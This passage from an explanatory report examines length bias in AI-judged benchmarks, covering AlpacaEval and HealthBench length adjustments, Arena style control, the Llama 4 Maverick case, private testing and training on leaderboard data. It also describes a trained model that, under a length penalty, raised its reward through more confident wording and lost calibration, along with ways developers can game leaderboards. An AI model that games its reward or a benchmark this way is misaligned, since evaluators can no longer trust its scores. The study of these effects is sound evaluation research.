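The correction shrank the gap in win rate between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers from 41.4 points to 9.7. Asking for detail raised the model's raw win rate by 14.3 points but its corrected one by only 1.6. Its concise answers still lost 8.1 points after the correction, which may be fair if they left out something useful. For Claude 2.1, the gap narrowed only from 15.2 points to 12.1, so a developer could still have raised that model's score by asking it for more detail.

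The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison. The correlation rose from 0.927 to 0.975 with the Arena ranking that Dubois and colleagues had used, but only from 0.944 to 0.953 with the August 2024 ranking, which included more models.

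Agreement with Arena is an imperfect test because Arena's voters also tend to choose longer answers. But if GPT-4's bias toward length had only matched the voters', removing it from the scores should have lowered the agreement. Agreement rose instead, which suggests that GPT-4 favored length more than the voters did.

### The HealthBench adjustment

HealthBench has no fixed opponent, and OpenAI corrects its scores with a straight line. The company introduced the adjustment in April 2026 and used it again in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card, which is a document that reports a model's safety and capability tests. OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. It then calculates

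length-adjusted score = raw score − slope × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Scores run from 0 to 100. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

The adjustment reverses the order of two models in the August card:

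| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HealthBench score | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| Average length | 1,922 | 1,567 |
| Characters below 2,000 | 78 | 433 |
| Adjustment | 78 ÷ 500 × 2.99 = +0.5 | 433 ÷ 500 × 2.99 = +2.6 |
| Length-adjusted score | 51.4 | 53.3 |

Luna goes from 0.2 points behind to 1.9 ahead. To see how much this depends on OpenAI's estimate, one can calculate the slope at which the two models would tie:

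break-even slope = difference in raw score ÷ (difference in length ÷ 500)

Luna and GPT-5.5 Instant had almost equal raw scores, and Luna's answers were 18% shorter. Their adjusted scores would be equal at a slope of 0.2 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.28 points per 500 characters. OpenAI's slope is more than ten times as steep, so Luna would still have the higher adjusted score if the true slope were much lower than OpenAI's.

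Other comparisons depend heavily on the exact slope. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra has a raw score of 58.7 at 2,285 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol has 55.6 at 1,764. Both have an adjusted score of 57.0. The two tie at a slope of 2.98, which is almost exactly the one OpenAI uses. Terra would lead by half a point at a slope of 2.5, and Sol would lead by the same amount at 3.5.

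The largest change is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which compares five models. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score, 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. The adjustment deducted 13.3 points, leaving it with the lowest adjusted score of the five, 50.9.

### Why the slopes differ

The slope for Hard is almost twenty times the slope for Consensus. The August card doesn't explain the difference, but the versions leave very different amounts of room for improvement. According to Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), who introduced HealthBench, Consensus covers 34 especially important aspects of model behavior that physicians agreed on. Most models already do well on these. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5 and earlier models, GPT-4o scored 88.7 on Consensus, 32.0 on HealthBench and 0.0 on Hard.

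As the rice example showed, extra text can earn points only for criteria that the answer hasn't already met. The table compares each slope with the points GPT-5.6 Sol missed, using its raw scores from the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Version | Slope per 500 characters | Sol's raw score | Missing points | Slope as share of missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 6.7% |
| Hard | 3.92 | 31.1 | 68.9 | 5.7% |
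| Professional | 1.47 | 64.1 | 35.9 | 4.1% |
| Consensus | 0.20 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 4.3% |

By this measure, the slopes differ by less than a factor of two. The calculation is rough, because OpenAI estimated the slopes from several models and some of the missing points are penalties that more text can't recover. Professional may have a lower slope than its missing points suggest because answers to its questions are already long. Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters on Professional and 1,764 on HealthBench.

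If room for improvement explains the slopes, they should shrink as models get better. OpenAI used the same four slopes in April and September 2026. Between those dates, its best raw score on Professional rose from 57.2 to 68.2, which reduced the room for improvement by about a quarter. The deduction may therefore have become too large for the newest models.

### Useful content

The main objection to both corrections is that they remove credit for useful content along with credit for padding, since models that write longer answers usually include more content. OpenAI measured its slope by changing the verbosity of the same models, so differences in ability can't explain it. But the slope still combines the effects of added content, extra chances to score and the judge's preference for length. In the earlier invented example, padding produced only a sixth of the gain from longer answers, so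 subtracting the whole gain would remove six times as much as the judge's preference for length had added.

OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information. It argues for the adjustment because unnecessary length makes an answer less useful, and because developers could otherwise raise their scores by having their models write more, without making them more useful or safe. A model can still gain from writing more if the extra text adds more points than the adjustment subtracts.

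It helps to publish both the raw and adjusted scores, as OpenAI does. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 52.1 at 1,514 characters, so it beat GPT-5.5 Instant with or without the adjustment. When the two scores rank models differently, the reader has to decide how much a shorter answer is worth to a doctor or patient. The slope can't be used for this, because it only measures how many points extra text typically earns.

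### One slope for every developer

OpenAI's slope comes from its own models, and other companies' models may gain more or less from length. In the test on Med Evidence Bench, DeepSeek's score on standardized cases rose almost twice as fast as Qwen's as responses got longer.

The choice of slope matters most for models that write long answers. In July 2026, Anthropic applied OpenAI's adjustment to Claude Opus 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The score fell from 67.1 to 57.8 on HealthBench and from 73.4 to 59.8 on Professional. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the 13.6-point deduction on Professional implies that the answers averaged about 6,600 characters, twice the length of Sol's. If Claude gained only half as much from length as OpenAI's models, its adjusted score on Professional should have been about 66.6.

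Giving each model its own slope would fit the data better, but it would also give developers a way to manipulate the result. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this on AlpacaEval. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the opponent's and about the same length. The short answers nearly all lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if its answers were longer. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

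They countered the manipulation by adding a small penalty for large values of φ when fitting the formula, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. This reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. This manipulation doesn't work on a shared slope such as OpenAI's, because a model's own answers don't affect the slope. An independent group could test how well the shared slope fits by measuring the slope for several developers' models and reporting how the ranking changes across the range of slopes.

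### Straight lines and short answers

A straight line assumes that 500 characters are worth the same at any length. If returns diminish, the line deducts too much from long answers and gives back too little to short ones. The invented model from earlier had an overall slope of 0.064 per 1,000 characters. With 1,400 characters as the neutral length, its adjusted scores are:

| Average length | Raw score | Length-adjusted score |
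|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.42 | 0.471 |
| 1,200 | 0.48 | 0.493 |
| 2,400 | 0.54 | 0.476 |

The adjustment reduces the spread from 0.12 to about 0.02, but length still affects the adjusted score, which is now highest at a medium length, near the point where extra text raises the raw score as fast as the adjustment lowers it. A developer who knows the slope can aim for that length.

A linear adjustment for length also gives points to nearly empty answers. On HealthBench Hard, an empty answer that met no criteria would have a raw score of 0 but an adjusted score of 15.7. GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score was 20.2.

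The length penalty is unlikely to make very short answers a winning strategy. Cutting 500 characters from an answer on Hard raises the adjusted score only if the raw score falls by less than 3.92 points, and a model that keeps cutting will soon have to remove its most valuable content. OpenAI notes that its prompts don't give models details of the penalty, so a model can't adapt its answers to it during the test, but a developer could still train the model to write shorter ones.

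### Prompts that need longer answers

Some prompts call for longer answers than others, and Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that length corrections should allow for this. They studied reward models trained on human choices between answers, and split the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. They tested two existing corrections, one that balances the training data and one that separates length from quality inside the reward model.

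Their own method also produces a quality score and a length score for each answer, but adds a component that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced training data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
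| Length separated from quality | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both uniform corrections raised accuracy on length-neutral pairs and lowered it on length-sensitive ones. The prompt-dependent method was a compromise between these results and had the highest overall accuracy, though only by one point.

The failure rates overstate the harm because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by which answer people chose, not by what the prompt required. A reward model that always favors length will do well on pairs where people chose the longer answer, even if they chose it for a poor reason, so any correction will appear to do damage on those pairs. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, but people's preference for length may have contributed to that too.

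Neither benchmark's correction adapts to the prompt in this way. AlpacaEval's prompt term accounts for difficulty but keeps the effect of length the same for every prompt. Giving each HealthBench prompt its own neutral length would shift every model's score by the same amount, because all models answer the same prompts. To change the ranking, the slope would have to be lower for prompts that need long answers.

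### When a correction shifts the problem

Correcting for length may also lead developers to train models with other faults. *Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. It compared no penalty, a moderate penalty and a larger one, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
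|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. According to the paper, the model could no longer raise its reward by writing more and became more confident instead. Expressions of doubt take up space, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. But the shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

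A length penalty could also encourage flattery. The paper examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict online and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

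These results concern rewards used in training. Adjusting a published score does not itself change any model, so the same problem would arise only if developers trained or selected models to do well on the adjusted score. Length corrections also do not always reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B with a reward model lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 62.7 to 60.5, but only to 61.9 with a length correction.

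*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a correction on the answers a model gives after training with it, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 published works it reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough to show that the original bias was gone and that no other had replaced it.

### Locally fitted calibration

Huang and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve. Their method, which they tested mainly on reward models, works as follows:

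1. Collect a large set of answers with their lengths and scores.
2. For each answer, fit a short line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Read off the score that this line predicts at the answer's length.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.

Another way to adjust for length is to fit a curve of score against length, so that an answer does well if it scores higher than others of about the same length. The curve can be steep for short answers and flat for long ones, so it handles diminishing returns better than a single slope. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this method doesn't require data on which model wrote an answer or which prompt it belongs to.

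Huang and colleagues compared local calibration with a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Across 33 reward models, local calibration raised the average score by 3.11 points and the fixed penalty by 2.18. The fixed penalty was too weak for some reward models and too strong for others, because they score on different scales. When GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, local calibration agreed with Arena about as well as the length-controlled win rate did, at 0.974 against 0.975 on the older ranking.

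The method assumes that true quality does not vary with length on average. If longer answers really are better, the curve includes that difference, and subtracting the curve removes it from the scores. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the curve in such cases, but this requires choosing how much to subtract.

Fitting one curve to all prompts can also overcorrect for length among answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* repeated the calibration with five reward models. With all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favored shorter ones, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Using the calibrated rewards to pick the best of several answers raised the length-controlled win rate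 in two cases and lowered it in two.

### Length limits and stricter criteria

A benchmark could limit length instead of estimating its effect, for example by telling every model to answer in at most 1,500 characters. Models would then have to choose what to include and could not gain by adding more. But the limit would have to suit the prompt, and the test would partly measure how well models follow length instructions. It would also no longer show how long a model's answers are without a limit, which is part of what users experience.

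Stricter criteria address the content directly. A rubric can deduct points for repetition and errors, or give credit for minor details only if the answer also gets the main point right. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the criteria this way repaired more of the damage from training than shortening the answers did. But experts have to write the criteria and judges have to apply them correctly, whereas a program can measure length by counting characters.

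The rice example shows why a length adjustment can't replace good criteria. If the long answer were 1,000 characters longer than the short one, adjusting by HealthBench's slope would cut the long answer's lead from 0.13 to 0.07, and it would still win despite its false claim about reheating. An 8-point penalty for that claim would put the short answer ahead without a length adjustment.

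## What this does to leaderboards

Leaderboards turn scores into ranks, which can make small differences look large. When many models have nearly equal scores, a style advantage too small to notice in a single answer can move a model up several places. Developers control their models' style and often test several versions before choosing one to release.

### How little it takes to change a rank

On Arena's text leaderboard of November 18, 2026, 59 points separated 1st place from 30th, an average of about two points between neighbors. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes. The models in 20th to 30th place all scored between 1491 and 1501.

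Suppose the model in 27th place, at 1494, starts to sound more confident, and this raises its share of the votes against an equally strong opponent from 50% to 51%. In rating points, the gain is

400 × log₁₀(0.51 ÷ 0.49) ≈ 7

The model's score rises to 1501, level with the models in 20th to 22nd place. Only one vote in a hundred has changed, and the answers are no more correct than before.

Length could affect rankings much more on a leaderboard that didn't control for it. In 2024, LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, which equals about 43 points for each unit of extra length. That would lift a model from 27th place to 3rd. Arena's style control removes most of this advantage, but it has no term for confident wording.

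Arena's rank spread shows some of the uncertainty in a model's rank. For the model in 27th place, it ran from 13th to 48th. But the spread only covers chance variation in the votes. The model in 20th place had 99,520 votes and a margin of error of 4 points, so a 7-point advantage from style would have exceeded the margin. Collecting more votes would shrink the margin without reducing that advantage.

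### The incentive to tune for the judge

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes Chatbot Arena as the de facto standard for comparing models, with great influence on the press and the industry. It also notes that a developer often ends up with several candidate versions of a new model, similar in overall quality but with different strengths. A clear lead on a leaderboard can determine which version the developer releases.

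A developer can therefore tune its models to the judge's preferences without meaning to. If voters slightly favor long or enthusiastic answers, and the developer keeps releasing whichever candidate model scores highest, its models' answers will tend to become longer and more enthusiastic.

Deliberate tuning can take little effort. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a developer choose its model's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. A few lines in that prompt can change tone and layout without retraining. Training on a judge's scores tunes a model further, as the experiments with rubrics showed. In an extreme case from 2024, researchers got high scores on automatic benchmarks by giving the same uninformative output for every prompt.

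### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for voters came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's April 5 announcement, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (now Arena), but that score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version of Maverick ranked 2nd on Arena's leaderboard, or 5th with style control. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which it consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reports that this was below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

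In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized and optimized for human preference. Arena also said it was changing its rules to prevent a repeat.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Despite its headline, the article notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He said users saw uneven quality because of early problems with the services running the new models.

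Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting probably explain only a small part of its lead over the released version. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the model also dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone and emoji as well. But the experimental version may also have been better at conversation, in which case voters were right to prefer it. The ranking was misleading either way, because people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one voters had judged.

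### Private testing

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested many versions besides the one it advertised. They combined records of about 2 million Arena battles and tracked models that appeared under anonymous names between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 of these to Meta and 10 to Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. Arena published a score only if the developer released the model, so a developer could test many versions and release the one that did best.

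Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Each measured score is the true score plus an error that depends on which votes happened to come in. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

expected highest score = true score + c × σ

where c is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. On the November 2026 leaderboard, models with about 3,000 votes had margins of 13 points, so σ was about 6.6. The luckiest of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points too high, and the luckiest of 50 about 15.

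Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which developed these models and competes on Arena.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from the noise.

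Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's estimate of how much developers gain. Singh and colleagues found a large benefit from testing many versions in a simulation, but their figures conflict. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 15 points calculated above for identical versions. Arena added that this gain fades as new votes come in after release.

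New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from style. If one of 27 versions scored highest because voters liked its tone, they'll probably keep liking it. Arena regards this kind of selection as a benefit of testing because it helps developers find their best model. Whether the chosen model is the best depends on how well voters' preferences measure quality. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private versions' scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can tell what the selection favored.

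The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues concluded that only some developers knew they could test many versions, and they found no private models from academic labs. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had room for. It first defended the policy by saying it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, since developers could still pick the highest scorer from dozens of versions and leave the other scores unpublished.

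Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its changelog, in September 2025 it began marking an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after release. To address the Maverick problem, Arena's 2026 policy requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Developers can still test several versions privately and choose among them.

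### Training on the leaderboard's own data

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data through its models' battles, and Google 19.2%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of such data to measure its effect. GPT-4o then judged their answers to the Arena-Hard prompts against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

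| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned to do well on Arena-style prompts without improving in general. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence about a leaderboard based on live human votes.

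Both interpretations go somewhat beyond the evidence. MMLU doesn't test whether a model can write a clear explanation or follow a complicated request, so the copies trained on Arena data may have become more useful in ways it doesn't measure. But Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard to predict Arena rankings, so at least some of the gain would probably carry over to human voters. The experiment also doesn't separate better content from a style that GPT-4o happened to rate highly.

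### What a confidence interval leaves out

A leaderboard's margins of error assume that each verdict measures what the benchmark claims to measure. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested part of this assumption on Arena-Hard by checking whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own marks. In each comparison, the judge scored the two answers on the same five criteria that Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues had used, then gave an overall verdict, all on five-point scales. A regression predicted the verdict from the five marks, f₁ to f₅:

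predicted verdict = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅

The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the marks, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way, and used whichever fitted better. They then calculated

unexplained share = Σ(verdict − predicted verdict)² ÷ Σ(verdict − average verdict)²

The unexplained share would be 0 for a judge that always derived its verdict from its marks by the same formula, and high for a judge that often preferred one of two answers it had marked as equal on all five criteria.

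| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

These shares probably overstate how far the judges departed from the rubric. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should matter for the subject. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry would be following that instruction, but a single formula for all 500 prompts couldn't predict its verdicts. The judges were also small or old models, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

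Scores on the five criteria were closely correlated, above 0.93 for most pairs, so a model that scored well on style nearly always scored well on correctness too. Separate scores therefore add little information about why one model beat another.

After Arena-Hard converted the verdicts into ratings, the share of the variation that the marks explained rose to 99.8%. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. But averaging can also reduce unexplained variation legitimately, by cancelling out random errors. If each verdict contains a random error of 1 point, the error in an average over 500 prompts is 1 ÷ √500, or about 0.045 points.

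Averaging doesn't reduce systematic error. Suppose the judge also shifts every verdict 0.1 points toward the longer answer. A model that always writes more than its opponent still gains the full 0.1 points after averaging, over twice the random error. Arena-Hard estimates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the existing verdicts and recalculating the ratings. Every sample contains the same bias toward length, so the interval is narrow but centered on the wrong value. It shows how much the score might change with similar prompts and the same judge, but not how much it would change with a judge that ignored length.

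### Whose taste a single ranking represents

Even when votes are reliable, a single ranking can hide disagreement between voters. Suppose 60% of the votes come from people who want detail, and they choose the wordy model A over the terse model B 70% of the time. The other 40% come from people who want brevity, and they choose A 30% of the time. Model A gets 54% of the votes (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%) and ranks first, although people who want brevity choose B 70% of the time. Style control doesn't solve this, because it estimates one average effect of length for everyone.

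Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure how much individual Arena voters differ. From a 2023 dataset of 13,383 users, they took 115 who had each voted in at least 25 battles and calculated a separate model ranking for each person. They compared each ranking with the overall one, using only models that the person had judged. With the Bradley-Terry method, the average rank correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo, the chess system that adjusts ratings a little after every game, the average was 0.43.

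Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users. But the 115 users wrote only 59 prompts each on average, and the dataset covers 20 models, so each user's ranking rests on about six battles per model. A win rate from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Even if all the users had the same taste, their rankings would differ a great deal by chance.

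The gap between the two methods also suggests a problem with sparse data. Bradley-Terry can give a model an extreme rating after a few wins or losses, while Elo limits how far each vote can move a rating. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley-Terry may be more sensitive to individual preferences. They tested whether the average correlations differed from zero, but that test doesn't show how low the correlations would fall by chance alone. Simulating 115 voters who have identical tastes and cast as many votes as the real ones would show this.

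People differ in what they want from an answer, so the example of the two groups is realistic, but this study can't show how large the differences are. It is clearer that Arena's voters aren't a random sample of the public. Singh and colleagues say the voters lean toward software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of voters also changes, with prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model's rank can therefore change because different people are voting.

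### Comparing scores from different sources

Scores from two developers may not be comparable even when they come from the same benchmark. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's formula lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score in the GPT-6 Astra card to 60.5. Whether Sol beats Claude Opus 5 depends on which scores a reader compares:

| Scores compared | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
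| Both raw | 73.4 | 64.1 | Claude by 9.3 |
| Both adjusted | 59.8 | 60.5 | Sol by 0.7 |
| Claude raw, Sol adjusted | 73.4 | 60.5 | Claude by 12.9 |
| Claude adjusted, Sol raw | 59.8 | 64.1 | Sol by 4.3 |

The last two comparisons are mistakes, but they are easy to make if a chart or news report doesn't label its scores. Comparing two raw scores ignores that Claude's answers were about twice as long. Comparing two adjusted scores relies on OpenAI's slope of 1.47 points per 500 characters, and the models would tie if the slope were about 1.37. Nobody has measured the slope for Claude, so Sol's 0.7-point lead is not evidence that Sol is better.

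Claude Opus 4.8 judged Claude Opus 5's answers, so self-preference within the model family may also have raised the score. A different judge might have been stricter or more lenient with everyone. Testing for these effects would require giving both models' answers to the same judges, preferably including one from a third company.

A model's name may not identify which version was tested. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI reports a raw score of 56.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, 7.5 points lower than its score in the GPT-6 Astra card. The August card covers a new version for ChatGPT, while OpenAI kept using an earlier version with the same name in its coding tools. A reader who knew only the name could attribute the difference to the judge or to length.

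### What to publish beside a score

A reader can check for most of these problems if a benchmark publishes six things beside each judged score:

- The **raw score** shows what the judge awarded before any correction.
- The **mean answer length** shows whether one model had more room to earn points.
- The **length-adjusted score** shows how the ranking changes under the developer's own estimate of the length effect.
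- The **slope**, or the formula if the adjustment isn't a straight line, lets readers repeat the calculation and find the value at which two models would tie.
- The **judge**, including its version and instructions, shows whether two scores come from the same standard and whether self-preference is likely.
- The **reference model**, if there is one, shows which opponent a win rate refers to, or which model wrote the reference answers or rubric.

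OpenAI's August card gives Sol's score on HealthBench Professional as "54.0 (56.6, 2,894)", meaning the adjusted score, the raw score and the mean length in characters. It also gives the slope for each version of the benchmark, but doesn't name the judge beside these results. Anthropic gave the adjusted and raw scores for Claude Opus 5 and named the judge. The Med Evidence Bench paper gives each model's raw score, adjusted score and average length, along with the slopes used in the adjustment.

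Answer length also matters on leaderboards that rank models by people's votes rather than a model judge's. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a leaderboard of user preferences, covers style control, the effect of each style feature on scores, and response lengths. Arena's help page lists the usual columns on its leaderboards as rank, rank spread, score with its margin of error, number of votes and price, but not answer length. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its conversations, and outsiders can use those conversations to calculate average answer lengths for the models in them.
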